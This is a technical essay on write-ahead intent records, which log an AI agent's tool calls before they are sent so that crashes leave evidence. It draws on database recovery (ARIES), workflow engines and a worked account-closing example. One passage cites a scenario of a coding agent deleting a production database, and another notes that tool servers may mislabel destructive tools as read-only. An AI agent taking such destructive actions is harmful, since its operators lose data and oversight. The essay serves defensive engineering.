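# Write-ahead intent records for irreversible AI agent actions

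## Why an interrupted agent action is hard to account for

An AI agent is a language model connected to software that carries out the actions specified in the model's output, such as deleting files, paying refunds or sending email. A write-ahead intent record is a log entry describing such an action, which the software stores before it sends the action. If the computer, the software or the network then fails partway, the entry survives, and whoever restarts the agent or investigates the failure at least knows that the action may have happened. The technique comes from databases, which for decades have logged each change before making it. It matters most for irreversible actions, whose effects no later action can undo, such as sending an email or deleting the only copy of some data.

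### How a tool call travels

A language model on its own only produces text. The harness is the program that turns this text into action. *Anatomy of an Agent Harness* (Joshi, 2026) uses the term for everything between a person and a model provider that a multi-step agent needs to run. The harness offers the model a list of tools, which are operations the harness can carry out. OpenAI's developer guide *Function calling* gives the example of issuing a refund for a lost order. A tool call is the model's request to use one of these tools, and it goes through four stages.

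1. The model proposes. Its reply names the tool, gives the arguments in a structured format and carries an identifier for this particular call.
2. The harness sends. It reads the proposal, decides whether to allow it, and passes the request to the target service, which is the outside system that the call changes, such as a database, a payment provider or a mail server.
3. The target service acts. It removes the file, moves the money or delivers the message. The lasting change that results is the call's effect.
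4. The reply returns. The service reports back, the harness matches the report to the call by its identifier, as Anthropic's *Handle tool calls* describes, and passes the result to the model with the next request.

The model neither sends the request nor makes the change itself. According to Anthropic's *How tool use works*, the company's model, Claude, receives only a tool's description and whatever result comes back. If no result comes back, asking the model what happened does not help, because it has no other source of information. A note in the agent's memory is not much more reliable. The engineering essay *Your Agent Needs a Write-Ahead Log* points out that a remembered line such as "invoice already sent" could be true, out of date, or a guess left over from a failed run.

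Anthropic runs some tools, including web search and code execution, on its own servers. A call to one of these tools usually appears in the harness only after it has finished, so the harness cannot log it in advance. Intent records therefore work only for calls that pass through the harness.

*UndoBench* (Sah, Sah and colleagues, 2026), a benchmark of how agents recover from faults, distinguishes between sending a request, the change that the remote service commits, and the business result that the task was meant to achieve. The harness can send a request that changes nothing, or it can fail to receive confirmation of a change that went through. In the paper's example, a payment gateway commits the charge for a subscription renewal, but the connection drops before the confirmation arrives, so the agent receives only a timeout. Retrying at that point charges the customer twice, and in the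 benchmark's tests blind retries often duplicated effects.

When the harness gets no reply, the silence doesn't show whether the request was never sent, was lost on the way, is still being carried out, or was completed but the confirmation was lost. Even a definite message can mislead. Joshi interrupted a 30-second command in Crewroom, the harness on which the catalogue mainly draws. In all three runs, the result immediately read "aborted before completion", but the command kept running and finished its side effect. That command ran on the same machine, and even less information is available to the harness when the action runs on another company's service.

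### The account-closing example

Suppose a company's agent is closing customer account 4417. It has to export the customer's data to an archive, delete the storage volume vol-17, refund $40, and send a closing email, in that order. The export succeeds. The model then proposes the deletion, and the harness crashes during that step.

*LogAct* (2026), which describes a design for agents built around a shared log, notes that a machine crash destroys any state held only in memory. After this crash, only what the harness had already stored remains. An obvious way to keep a log is to write each entry when the reply arrives, because there is no result to record until then. With that design, the log for account 4417 contains only the successful export, just as it would if the harness had crashed before the model proposed a deletion. Someone who finds vol-17 missing on Monday morning and checks the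 log will find no record of the deletion.

Common tracing software has this gap too. OpenTelemetry, a widely used open standard for recording what programs do, divides its records into units called spans, each with a start time, an end time and a status. *A^2E* (2026), an auditing engine for agents, builds its traces from spans, which work well for comparing where two runs diverge or which step was slow. But arminru (2019), a member of the OpenTelemetry project, observed that the components that send spans to storage receive only finished ones, and proposed letting them send open ones as well. In *Spans for long running tasks*, a later discussion among OpenTelemetry users, a participant described the same behaviour in the Python version and suggested sending a start record immediately and an end record later. That start record is very nearly an intent record, though the complaint was about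 slow tasks rather than agents.

Newberg (2024), the technical chief of the monitoring company Embrace, encountered the problem on mobile phones. Users began a large upload and switched to another app, and the operating system killed the first app. The app's developers could not see the upload that had caused the trouble because it had started but never ended.

Finished entries can also disappear. *orphan sweep*, a documentation page for a tracing plugin, warns that spans still in a memory buffer are lost in a hard crash because the routine that normally flushes them never runs. In the account-closing case, the export's entry could be lost too, leaving the log empty.

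Even a log meant to prevent repeated actions can fail if the agent records each action only after performing it. *the ledger problem* (2026), a personal blog post, recommends that an agent check a ledger of side effects before each action, skip the action if it is listed, and otherwise perform it and record it on success. This prevents repeats as long as the agent writes the entry. If it crashes after sending an email but before recording it, the restarted agent finds no entry and sends the email again.

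Investigators usually have to turn to other evidence. *Auditable Agents* (2026) treats missing logs as normal in agent deployments, because people copy an agent's output into reports and tickets that omit the execution data, and several vendors may each hold part of the trace. The storage provider may well know what happened to vol-17, but the one-entry log gives an investigator no reason to ask.

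### Intent records and unknown outcomes

An intent record closes that gap. It is a durable log entry that describes a tool call, written before the harness sends the call. When the result arrives, the harness closes the intent record by writing a completion record with the result. An intent record without a completion record is an open intent. A sent call has an unknown outcome when the harness cannot tell whether it took effect.

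*Building a Self-Recovering AI Agent* gives an example of an open intent. The saved session of a crashed agent ends with a call to deploy a service named api-prod, with no entry for the response. A reader can't determine from the log whether the deployment happened, but can see exactly which call to check.

For account 4417 the two designs leave the following behind, if the harness had stored the intent for the deletion before it crashed:

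| Step | Log written after each reply | Log with intent records |
|---|---|---|
| Export data to the archive | One entry: succeeded | Intent record and completion record |
| Delete vol-17 | Nothing | Intent record only (open intent) |
| Refund $40 | Nothing | Nothing |
| Send closing email | Nothing | Nothing |

The middle column doesn't distinguish the deletion from the refund and the email. The right-hand column does, because it has an entry for the deletion and blanks for the other two. Those blanks show that neither the refund nor the email was sent, provided that the harness always stores an intent record before sending a call and the log is intact.

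No local log can rule out a crash between an external effect and the record of its result, because the effect takes place on somebody else's machine. *L3M* (2026) describes a harness that stores its records before anything leaves the process, and acknowledges that the effect and the record of its result are still two separate operations. A crash between them leaves an open intent, where the journal has the intention but nobody knows the outcome. *Write-Ahead Logging for AI Agents*, a blog post that applies the database technique to agents, claims that a journal of intentions and outcomes makes each side effect happen exactly once. That holds for calls whose outcome reached the journal, but not for open intents.

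Joshi's catalogue includes a rule based on the same view. The harness logs any call with side effects before the tool starts, and after a crash it gives any call without a result a placeholder that reads "outcome unknown, check before repeating". Joshi acknowledges that the rule is flawed, because in Crewroom a call that never started gets the same label after a crash, even though it certainly did nothing. This is the safer error, but it means someone has to make a needless check.

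*Engineering Reliable Coding Agents* (2026) proposes testing a log by stopping the process partway through a job, deleting nothing, and checking whether a replacement can tell from the stored records alone which work is complete, which is pending, and which outside effects are uncertain. The one-entry log for account 4417 fails this test because a replacement would classify the deletion as pending.

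### Reversible, compensatable and irreversible actions

How much an unknown outcome matters depends on what can be done about the effect. Sah and colleagues sort actions into three classes. An action is reversible if a later action can restore the earlier state. For example, someone who creates a release tag in the version-control system Git can delete it. An action is compensatable if a new action can counteract its effect without erasing that it happened. A refund offsets a subscription charge, but the customer's statement still shows both. An action is irreversible if no later action can remove its effect, and their example is an urgent alert to an engineer's pager. They class nine of the twelve workflows in their main test as compensatable, two as irreversible and one as reversible.

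The same kind of action can fall into different classes. Sah and colleagues classify a cross-border wire transfer as compensatable, while *The Compensating Transaction Your Agent Never Runs* (2026) uses a cleared wire transfer as its example of an irreversible action. Both can be right, because the class depends on the bank, whether the money has cleared, and whether the recipient will send it back. So a harness can't determine an action's class from the tool's name alone.

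The harness also cannot rely on the labels that tools carry today. The Model Context Protocol is a standard for connecting models to tools. Its maintainers' blog (2026) lists four yes-or-no hints that a tool's author may attach: whether the tool only reads, whether its changes are destructive, whether repeating a call is safe, and whether it reaches outside systems. A harness must treat all four as untrusted unless it trusts the server that supplies them. None of the hints covers whether anyone can undo the effect. The protocol contrasts "destructive" with "additive", and an additive change can still be irreversible. For example, an email adds a message to an inbox and destroys nothing, but nobody can take it back.

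The steps for account 4417 cover all three classes. The export is reversible, since the company can delete the archive copy. The refund is compensatable by a new charge. The closing email is irreversible. Whether the company can recover from deleting vol-17 depends on the export. If the archive holds everything the volume held, the company can rebuild the data on a new volume. If the export missed a folder, the deletion is irreversible for that folder, because vol-17 had the only copy. The completion record for the export shows only that the export tool reported success, so the company can't tell from it whether a folder is missing.

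### Four questions about vol-17

After the crash, the engineer on duty has an open intent for the deletion and four questions.

- Was the deletion sent? The harness may have crashed in the moment between storing the intent record and sending the request, in which case the volume is untouched.
- Did it happen? A request that left the harness may have failed on the way, or the storage service may have carried it out and had nowhere to send the reply. It may also still be working on it.
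- Is it safe to repeat? A second deletion does no harm if vol-17 is still the same volume, or is simply gone. It does a great deal if another customer's new volume has since received that name. A repeat of the refund, had the crash come one step later, could pay the customer $80.
- Can it be undone? That turns on the archive, and on whether the storage provider keeps deleted volumes for a while.

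The engineer can't put these questions off by continuing the job, because the closing email presumably tells the customer that the company has removed the data, which is false if the deletion never happened. Restarting the job from the beginning repeats the deletion without answering the questions. *Agent Flight Recorder* (2026) opens its scenarios with a coding agent that deletes a production database. In that case, an investigator also has to find out which safeguard examined the call and whether a person approved it.

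Agent builders have borrowed most of their tools for these questions. Write-ahead logging is the database rule that the description of a change reaches durable storage before the change itself does. An idempotency key, from distributed systems, is an identifier sent with a request so that the target service carries it out only once, even if the request is repeated. A saga, which Hector Garcia-Molina and Kenneth Salem described for databases in 1987, splits a long task into separately committed steps and pairs each with a compensating action. These tools fit agents imperfectly because, as *LogAct* observes, a database transaction has a fixed structure with defined ways to undo and redo it, while an agent's action can be almost anything.

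## How databases and workflow engines recover from a crash

A database server that loses power mid-operation leaves a mess much like the one around vol-17. Some changes had reached the disk, others existed only in memory, and the process that made them is gone. Databases recover without human help by following two rules about the order of writes and using a number stored beside the data. A harness can follow similar rules, but storing such a number is harder because the data an agent changes usually sits in someone else's system.

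### The write-ahead rule and the commit rule

A database keeps its data in blocks called pages. To change an account balance, it reads the page into memory, changes it there, and writes it back to disk later. A transaction is a group of changes that must take effect together or not at all, such as the two halves of a bank transfer. Those changes may be on different pages, which reach the disk at different times. After a crash, the disk may therefore contain changes from an unfinished transaction and be missing changes from a finished one.

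The log exists to repair both kinds of damage. The best-known account of how to do it dates from 1992, when Mohan, Haderle and colleagues, in *ARIES*, described a recovery method that IBM built, to varying degrees, into its DB2 database and several other systems. It depends on two rules:

- **Write-ahead rule.** Before a changed page may replace the old version on disk, the log records that describe the change must already be on stable storage, meaning storage that survives a crash. At the least, this covers the information needed to undo the change.
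- **Commit rule.** A transaction counts as complete only when its commit record and all its earlier log records are on stable storage.

The write-ahead rule ensures that the database can always undo an unfinished transaction's changes, and the commit rule ensures that it can always restore a finished transaction's changes. Neither rule requires the changed pages to be on disk when the transaction commits. An intent record applies the write-ahead rule to a tool call.

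### The log sequence number and the page stamp

Every ARIES log record has a log sequence number (LSN), which increases as the log grows. An update record names the transaction and the page, points to the same transaction's previous record, and describes how to redo and undo the change. The description can give the old and new values or an operation, such as "add 5 to this field". Logging operations lets several transactions update the same field at once, but repeating an operation is unsafe because adding 5 twice adds 10, just as issuing a $40 refund twice pays out $80.

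ARIES prevents such repeats by storing on each page the LSN of the latest log record whose change the page contains. The database updates this LSN every time it changes the page, and writing the page to disk saves the data and the LSN together.

The database also periodically writes a checkpoint to the log. The checkpoint lists the active transactions and the pages whose latest changes aren't on disk yet, so that recovery doesn't have to start from the beginning of the log.

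### Two transactions and a power failure

Suppose five accounts, A to E, hold $100 each. Page P1 contains A, C and E, and page P2 contains B and D. Transaction T1 moves $50 from A to B and commits. Transaction T2 takes $30 from C and is meant to give $20 to D and $10 to E, but the power fails before it commits. No transaction was active at the last checkpoint, and every page was up to date on disk. Since then the stored log has gained six records:

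| LSN | Transaction | Record | Page | Stamp when redo reaches it | Redo? |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | T1 | Subtract $50 from A | P1 | 20 | No |
| 20 | T2 | Subtract $30 from C | P1 | 20 | No |
| 30 | T1 | Add $50 to B | P2 | 0 | Yes |
| 40 | T1 | Commit | none | none | none |
| 50 | T2 | Add $20 to D | P2 | 30 | Yes |
| 60 | T2 | Add $10 to E | P1 | 20 | Yes |

The database wrote P1 to disk once, just after record 20, so the copy on disk has stamp 20. It never wrote P2, so the copy on disk still has its older stamp, 0. On disk, A holds $50, C holds $70 and the other three hold $100 each. The total is $420, but it should be $500. B is missing money from a transfer that committed, and C has lost money to a transfer that didn't.

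On restart, ARIES goes through the log three times.

1. **Analysis.** Recovery reads forward from the checkpoint to the end of the log. It finds a commit record for T1 and none for T2, so T2 has to go. It also works out which pages may be out of date on disk, and from which record onwards: P1 from record 10 and P2 from record 30. Redo therefore starts at record 10.
2. **Redo.** Recovery reads forward again and compares each update's LSN with the stamp on its page. If the stamp is lower, the page lacks the change, so recovery applies it and raises the stamp. Otherwise it skips the record. It skips records 10 and 20, which P1 already contains, and applies 30, 50 and 60.
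3. **Undo.** Recovery works backwards through T2's updates. It takes $10 from E, takes $20 from D and returns $30 to C.

Redo restores T2's changes even though undo will then remove them. Mohan and colleagues call this repeating history. It returns the pages to their state at the moment of the crash, with A at $50, B at $150, C at $70, D at $120 and E at $110. Undo then doesn't need to check stamps, because every change it has to reverse is already on the pages. At the end, A has $50, B has $150, and C, D and E each have their original $100.

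Records 50 and 60 had reached stable storage before the power failed, but losing them would have done no harm. Under the write-ahead rule, if the log had lost those records, their changes could not have been on disk either.

The system can crash again during recovery, so ARIES logs the undo work too. For each change it reverses, it writes a compensation log record that describes the reversal and points to the next record to undo. In the example these are records 70, 80 and 90, for E, D and C respectively. Suppose the power fails again when the stored log ends at record 80. The next restart reapplies 70 and 80 if the stamps show that the pages lack them. It then follows the pointer in record 80 to record 20 and returns the $30 to C. E and D don't lose money twice, because ARIES never undoes a compensation record or undoes the same update more than once. According to Mohan and colleagues, several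 older systems repeated or reversed their own undo work, which caused severe problems for customers.

### Why the log alone cannot settle what happened to vol-17

Mohan and colleagues state the condition that all of this serves: recovery should redo a change only if it is certainly absent, and undo one only if it is certainly present. The log alone is not enough to determine this, because the six records in the example would be the same whether or not P1 had been written to disk after record 20. Recovery determines whether the change is present by comparing the log with the stamp.

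A harness can number its intent records as easily as a database numbers its log records. Suppose the deletion of vol-17 is record 60. To run the redo test, the harness would have to ask the storage provider for the number of the last intent record applied to vol-17. Providers don't normally keep this number, so the harness has nothing to compare with 60, and the intent stays open.

If the crash had come during the refund, repeating the refund would risk paying the customer twice, and reversing it could charge them $40 to cancel a refund that never happened. ARIES would do neither without evidence.

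Databases face a similar difficulty when one transaction changes data in several systems with separate logs. Mohan and colleagues say that such systems must use a form of two-phase commit. In this protocol, each system first stores a promise that it can commit, then waits for a coordinator's decision. If a system crashes while waiting, it restarts with the transaction "in doubt" and locks the affected data again until the decision arrives. The outcome is unknown here too, but all the parties have agreed in advance how to resolve it. Payment providers and mail servers rarely offer such an agreement to their customers' software.

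ARIES also treats erasing a file as a special case. A database controls its own disk, so it could make the erasure reversible, but it would have to copy the file's whole contents into the log. ARIES instead delays the erasure until the transaction is certain to commit, and lists it in the log as a pending action. If the system crashes before carrying out all the pending actions, recovery completes them.

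### Durable workflow engines

Databases protect data that they store themselves, while durable workflow engines are built for programs that call other companies' services. Such an engine runs a multi-step program and stores its progress so that another machine can continue it after a crash. Temporal, Restate and DBOS, for example, all save the results of finished steps.

DBOS's *How Workflows Work* describes the procedure in the most detail. Before a workflow starts, DBOS stores its input in a database. After each step, it stores the output, or the error if the step failed. Following a crash, it looks for workflows that have an input but no final output and reruns each from the beginning. When the program reaches a step with a saved output, DBOS returns that output without running the step. It runs the first step without a saved output normally. For account 4417, DBOS would return the export's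 saved result and then run the deletion, even if it had already happened before the crash.

Replay works only if the program is deterministic, meaning that the same inputs lead to the same steps in the same order. Anything unpredictable, such as reading the clock or calling an outside service, has to go inside a step, where the engine can save the result.

Recovery is least reliable for the step that was running when the crash came. Temporal's *Activity Definition* gives the example of a worker, the process that runs the steps, which completes a step and crashes just before reporting it. The stored history has no result, so the engine runs the step again, and a payment step could charge the customer twice. Temporal guarantees that a step with retries will be "observed as completed exactly once", but this covers only what the history shows. The step may have run several times, or run partway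 more than once.

Some descriptions of these engines claim stronger guarantees. The DBOS guide opens by saying that each function executes exactly once, and Kraft and Li, both of DBOS, claim exactly-once execution of workflow steps in the abstract of a research paper. But the guide later lists a weaker guarantee, that steps are "tried at least once", which is the accurate description for calls to outside services.

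Steps can also run twice without any crash. If Restate loses its connection to the program during a step, it starts a new attempt. The old attempt keeps running until its code finishes, and any requests it sends still go out, even though Restate discards its result. By default, Restate also suspends and retries a program that has added nothing to the log for more than a minute. Restate gives a three-minute call to a language model as an example of work that can take longer, so an ordinary agent may trigger a retry under the default setting.

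DBOS has a related problem with what it calls zombies. *Concurrent Executions* explains that the recovery software may wrongly treat a machine as failed and start its workflow elsewhere, so that two copies run at once. Each copy holds an ownership token, which DBOS checks whenever the copy tries to save a result. The old copy fails the check and stops, but the step it was running may already have changed an external system.

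For these reasons Temporal tells developers to make their steps idempotent, which means that running a step several times has the same result as running it once. It also suggests keeping steps small. If one step looks up a record, calls a service and writes a file, retrying it after the file write fails also repeats the service call. Splitting the step avoids that but makes the history longer. For calls that aren't naturally idempotent, both Temporal and Restate suggest idempotency keys, which work only if the target service checks them.

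An engine can do better in one case, when a step writes to the application's own database. According to DBOS's *Transactional Steps*, DBOS can save the step's output in the same transaction as the data. After a crash, either both are there or neither is, so a saved output proves that the write happened. The saved output serves the same purpose as the ARIES page stamp, since both are stored with the change they record. The method is limited to the company's own database. A payment provider, for example, won't let a customer's workflow engine write into the transaction that moves the money.

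Amazon Web Services (AWS) offers a setting that comes very close to an intent record. AWS's *Idempotency and retries* describes a START checkpoint for each step. By default, the software starts the step without waiting for confirmation that the checkpoint is stored, and it reruns the step after an interruption. In at-most-once mode, it waits for that confirmation before starting the step. If the step is then interrupted, replay raises an error instead of rerunning it. AWS recommends this mode for charging a card or sending a one-off text message. The at-most-once limit applies to each attempt, so the developer also has to turn off retries.

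This combination guarantees that the step runs at most once. AWS says the step runs exactly once, which isn't quite right, because a crash immediately after the checkpoint leaves a step that never ran. The setting also guarantees an error after such a crash, so that someone knows to check.

### Do agents break these methods?

*LogAct*, the paper by Meta researchers on the shared-log design for agents, argues that agents break the assumptions behind four classical ways of surviving failures. The table's middle columns give this argument. The last column considers an agent, like the one closing account 4417, that can use only a fixed set of narrow tools.

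| Method | What it assumes | Objection in *LogAct* | Agent with fixed tools |
|---|---|---|---|
| Write-ahead log | Structured changes with known redo and undo | An action can be any piece of code | Structure is available; undo exists for some tools |
| Replicated state machine | Each machine has a full copy of the state and gets the same results from the same commands | Effects happen outside, and the model's answers vary | Objection holds for effects, but not for the saved conversation |
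| Checkpoint | The system can save its state and return to it | Nobody can save and restore the outside world | Objection holds |
| Durable workflow | The developer sets the order of steps and the compensating actions in advance | The model chooses each step as it goes, with no prepared undo | Order is manageable; undo exists for some tools |

The objections to replicated state machines and checkpoints apply however much freedom the agent has. A replicated service recovers when a fresh machine runs the logged commands from the start or from a recent snapshot. If the harness did that for account 4417, it could send the refund again. Restoring a checkpoint of the harness would not bring back vol-17, which is on the provider's machines. *LogAct* adds that even if the agent's environment were small enough to copy, copying it might mean stopping every other agent that uses it.

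The objection to write-ahead logs is weaker for fixed tools. It concerns agents that write and run their own programs, and *LogAct* itself describes a range of agents that begins with static tool calls. The account-closing agent has four tools, each with a name and defined arguments, so a developer can determine beforehand what repeating each call would do and whether anything counteracts it. The closing email is still irreversible, as it would be if an ordinary program had sent it.

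*LogAct*'s objection that workflow engines need the developer to define the control flow upfront is the least convincing for these agents, because DBOS allows loops and branches as long as a replay takes the same path. A developer can therefore write the harness as a short loop that gets the next action from the model in one step and runs the chosen tool in another. DBOS saves the model's choice, so a replay follows it without calling the model again. *LogAct* relies on the same idea in its own design, and says that logging the model's output lets the conversation be replayed deterministically.

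The harness has to save the model's reply before acting on it. Mistral AI, which offers its own workflow engine, notes that a model call may return a different answer when the engine retries it. That is harmless if the harness lost the first answer before using it. But if the first answer had already led to a refund, the second might propose a different amount, and the log would have no record of the first answer.

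*Agent libOS* (Zhang, 2026) describes a runtime that applies part of the database method to typed operations, whose targets and permitted effects the software defines in advance. The runtime stores an intent before it sends an operation to an outside provider, much as the write-ahead rule requires. Its recovery differs from that of ARIES. If a crash leaves an operation sent but without a confirmed result, the runtime marks the outcome as unknown. It neither treats the missing reply as proof that nothing happened nor blindly resends the operation. It may ask the provider for a receipt, but only if the integration with that provider defines a way to do so. Zhang does not claim that the system can reverse irreversible effects.

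Fixed tools therefore remove much of the difficulty that *LogAct* attributes to agents, but they don't give the target service a page stamp. That problem predates agents. In Temporal's example, a payment and a badly timed crash are enough to cause the double charge, with no language model involved.

The tools have to be narrow as well as fixed. Many coding agents have a tool that runs any command the model writes. Its name never changes, but one call may delete a folder, restart a server and send a message. A crash can come between any two of these steps. The intent record would contain the whole command but would not show how far it got, and no developer could have prepared an undo for it.

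## What an intent record contains

The storage provider keeps no stamp showing whether the deletion of vol-17 went through, so the engineer has to determine this from other evidence, starting with the intent record. The harness writes that record before the outcome of the call is known. The record holds details that are easy to save at that moment but may be very hard to recover by Monday: which volume the name vol-17 referred to, who had approved the deletion, where the backup was, and how to ask the provider about the result.

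Zhang's runtime and the simulated tools in Li's *Where Does Exactly-Once Live?* (2026) together cover most of these fields. Li tested nine language models in Limbo, a sandbox of six services in which calls time out, fail or run twice. Each tool in Limbo has a machine-readable description of how to recover from a lost reply. Only the recovery software, not the model, can read this description.

### The full record for vol-17

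Suppose the harness stored this record late on Friday, 2 October 2026, just before sending the deletion:

```
written_at           2026-10-02 22:14:07 UTC

IDENTITY
run                  close-4417-a
step                 2
action_id            close-4417-a/2
agent                account-closer, release 12
authorised_by        account-closure policy, version 3;
                     M. Ortega, 22:11 UTC

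ACTION
tool                 delete_volume, version 2.4
arguments            {"force":false,"volume":"vol-17"}
arguments_hash       SHA-256 9c41...e07b
resolved_target      volume ID 6b1f-0d92, created 2024-03-11,
                     provider account acme-prod, region eu-west

STATE
precondition         volume detached; owner tag is 4417;
                     export step reported success
before_image         archive/4417/export-1 (1,204 files)

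RECOVERY
reversibility        irreversible (archive not compared with volume)
idempotency_key      close-4417-a/2
status_query         get_volume(6b1f-0d92); may lag by 60 seconds
compensating_action  restore archive/4417/export-1 to a new volume
deadline             2026-10-03 22:14 UTC (provider discards the key)

STATED REASON (written by the model)
type                 change-state
reason               "The customer has left and all their data
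                     is in the archive."
```

The identity fields record who acted and on whose authority. They also include an action identifier, which the completion record repeats so that readers can match each result to its call. The step number alone isn't enough for this, since a second run would also have a step 2. Zhang gives each logical operation a single identity, even if carrying it out takes several requests to the provider.

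The record keeps M. Ortega's approval for the investigator, and the harness shouldn't treat it as a standing permission. Zhang's runtime uses stored evidence only to explain past decisions, never to authorise new ones. If the harness is to send the deletion again on Monday, it has to check again that the agent may delete this volume.

The action fields record exactly what the harness was about to send. They include version numbers because the same stored text can mean different things in different versions. In Zhang's example, a task's policy can list the outside effects that the task may have. An empty list blocks all outside effects in the current format, but in the older format it meant that there was no limit.

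The harness needs the exact arguments in case it has to repeat the call. Limbo's billing service follows the payment company Stripe in rejecting a repeated idempotency key if the parameters have changed. The hash is a short fingerprint computed from the arguments. If the approval system stored one too, an investigator can compare the two hashes to check that M. Ortega approved the same call that the harness recorded. The harness has to put the arguments in a fixed order before hashing them, because the same arguments in a different order produce a different hash.

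Some arguments shouldn't stay in a log for years. Those of the closing email include the customer's name, address and the text of the message. The log could keep only a hash of them, but the harness couldn't rebuild the email from the hash to resend it. Zhang's runtime keeps full payloads for long-running tasks only if the operator opts in, and it won't continue a task automatically if a payload it needs is missing. Hashing also doesn't protect values that are easy to guess, such as refund amounts, because anyone can hash every plausible amount and compare the results.

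The record keeps both the name the model gave, vol-17, and the permanent ID the harness resolved it to, because the provider can reuse the name. The harness should also send the ID in the deletion request if the provider accepts it. Otherwise, the provider could reassign the name between the lookup and the deletion, and the record would identify a different volume from the one deleted.

The state fields record what made the deletion seem acceptable. The recovery process can recheck them before repeating anything, and an investigator can use them to distinguish a bad decision from a later change. Here they show that the harness relied only on the export tool's report of success. The before-image field points to the exported archive, which is the only copy left if the deletion went through.

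The recovery fields help determine whether the deletion happened, whether repeating it is safe, and whether anyone can undo it. Limbo's tool descriptions contain several of the same items, including a function that looks up the effect, the delay before an effect becomes visible, and a compensating action. The delay matters because an early lookup can miss a real effect. In Limbo, a search of the mail server's Sent folder runs 120 seconds behind, so an email that doesn't appear after 30 seconds may still have gone out. One of Limbo's social platforms has no way to list posts, so the status query for a post there would have to be blank. The blank field would at least show, before the harness sends the call, that there will be no way to check whether the post went through if the reply is lost.

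The record classes the deletion as irreversible but also names a compensating action. Both are correct, because the archive may be incomplete and the action may not fully undo the deletion. A more optimistic class wouldn't help, because, as Zhang points out, such a class describes how the provider behaves and doesn't supply a way to undo the effect.

The deadline shows how long the recovery information stays usable. An engineer who opens this record on Monday can see that the key expired on Saturday night, so the provider would treat a repeat as a new request. Repeating a deletion by permanent ID does little harm, but repeating the refund could pay out another $40.

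### What the shell command alone would leave

Many agents would delete the volume with a shell command such as `cloudvol delete vol-17`, and many logs would contain only that line. It would be a crude intent record, since it shows that the agent was about to delete something.

| What the engineer needs to know | Full record | Command only |
|---|---|---|
| Which volume was it? | ID 6b1f-0d92 in the production account | A name, in whichever account the machine was using |
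| Who allowed it? | The closure policy and M. Ortega | No information |
| Did it happen? | Look up the ID and allow for the 60-second delay | Look up the name, and perhaps find another customer's volume |
| Is it safe to repeat? | A repeat by ID can't reach a different volume | A repeat by name can |
| Can anyone undo it? | Perhaps, from the named archive | No pointer to a backup |
| Why did the agent do it? | The model's own statement, unverified | No information |

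The account is easy to overlook because command-line tools often read the account and region from a settings file. The same command could therefore act on a different account on a replacement machine. If the model had written `cloudvol delete "$OLD"`, the log wouldn't contain the volume's name either.

### Which calls need a record

An agent may read dozens of files for each one it changes, so a harness that writes an intent record for every call makes many extra writes to durable storage. Someone also has to investigate any open intent for a file read, even though the read couldn't have done any damage. Joshi's rule is to log any call with side effects, which avoids most of this, but the harness still has to determine which calls have them.

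Reading can also disclose information. A web search sends its query to another company, and if the query contains a customer's name, that disclosure can't be undone. In Zhang's design, each operation's contract specifies whether information flows in, out, both ways or not at all.

Sometimes how the harness can recover depends on a tool's arguments as well as on the tool. Limbo has one tool for publishing posts on several social platforms, and the recovery options depend on the platform. The tool accepts an idempotency key only for Mastodon. On Weibo, a new post takes 180 seconds to appear in the listing, and X offers no listing. Tools with the same purpose can also differ. Repeating a refund has no further effect in Limbo's billing service, but in the account-closing example it pays the customer again.

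So the people who run the harness need a table of their own. Each entry covers one version of one tool, split by argument where necessary, and gives the facts that the recovery fields need. The harness looks up each call before sending it:

- If the entry classes the call as a harmless read, the harness sends it without a record.
- If the entry describes a change, the harness copies the recovery fields into an intent record, fills in the rest, and only then sends the call.
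- If there is no entry, the harness writes a record and classes the call as irreversible.

A new version of a tool has no entry until someone has reviewed it. The model has no part in this process, even if it can estimate whether a deletion is reversible, because it is also the component proposing the deletion.

### What a tool's own hints are worth

Filling in that table is tedious, and the Model Context Protocol's hints, which date from March 2025, look like a shortcut. The protocol has since had a revision dated 28 July 2026 (Model Context Protocol, 2026), and its interest group on tool annotations is reviewing the existing set of four hints described earlier.

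Two of the hints, `destructiveHint` and `idempotentHint`, are directly relevant to recovery. If a tool has no hints, a client should assume that it makes changes, is destructive, is unsafe to repeat, and interacts with outside systems. The Model Context Protocol's maintainers chose these defaults to be cautious, but they report that many servers supply no hints and that clients vary in how strictly they apply the defaults.

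A wrongly positive `idempotentHint` is worse than a missing one. The maintainers give "safe to retry on failure" as an example of what a client may conclude from a positive hint. If the author of the refund tool set the hint to true by mistake, a lost reply could lead the harness to pay the refund twice. With no hint, the default would prevent the retry.

A developer can get a hint wrong by accident, for example by testing the tool only on successful calls, or by changing its behaviour and forgetting to update the hint. A hint is also a fixed property of the tool's definition, so it can't be right for every call if the tool's behaviour depends on its arguments, as with Limbo's publishing tool. A server can also deliberately label a tool read-only and have it delete files.

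A harness can safely trust an unknown server's hint that a tool is destructive, because if the hint is false, the result is at most an unnecessary record. Trusting a false "read-only" hint is unsafe, because a deletion would then leave no record. When the hints were still a proposal, Justin Spahr-Summers, one of the protocol's creators, asked what use a client could make of a flag it can't trust. Another participant, Basil Hosmer, argued that clients should ignore all hints from untrusted servers, which is slightly stricter than intent records require.

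The maintainers distinguish between a hint, which should still be useful if some servers get it wrong, and a contract, whose value depends on it being true. Automatic recovery needs a contract. Anyone who records a tool as safe to repeat should first call it twice in the provider's test environment and count the effects, even if they trust its author. A company that runs both the server and the harness can then publish the result and a reversibility class in the protocol's `_meta` field, which accepts custom data, though off-the-shelf clients won't read them.

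### Treating unclassified tools as irreversible

Treating an action as irreversible by default is safer because a mistake does less harm. If the action was in fact reversible, someone has to check an outcome that didn't matter much. A harness that wrongly treats an action as reversible may repeat a payment or delete data without a backup, assuming it can undo the action later. The protocol's defaults follow similar reasoning but don't cover reversibility, so the harness has to add this default itself.

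An obvious objection is that confirmation prompts would interrupt people too often. The protocol's maintainers say that developers of autonomous agents already treat these prompts as a nuisance and rely on sandboxes instead. If most tools are unclassified and every call to one interrupts a person, that person will soon approve everything without reading it, which is worse than having no prompt.

This objection is much weaker against records than against approval prompts. A harness can write a record for every unclassified call and block automatic retries, and neither step interrupts anyone. This takes one write to the log, plus a check if something goes wrong. Whether a person must approve the call beforehand is a separate decision, which can depend on the amount of money or data involved. The harness can also relax the rule for work inside a disposable sandbox with no network access, because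 the agent cannot reach an outside service from there.

### The model's stated reason

The harness can check the volume's ID with the provider and the approval with the approval system. It has no comparable way to check the reason, so the record keeps the reason in a separate group and marks it as the model's own words. The model wrote "All their data is in the archive," but the harness observed only "Export step reported success."

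*The Intent Declaration Primitive (IDP) for Agentic AI Systems* (Sato, 2026) sets out a detailed format for such statements. It is an individual's draft submitted to the Internet Engineering Task Force (IETF), which develops many internet standards. The latest version found is dated 30 June 2026 and expires on 30 December. Sato hopes it will become a standard, but it currently has no official standing.

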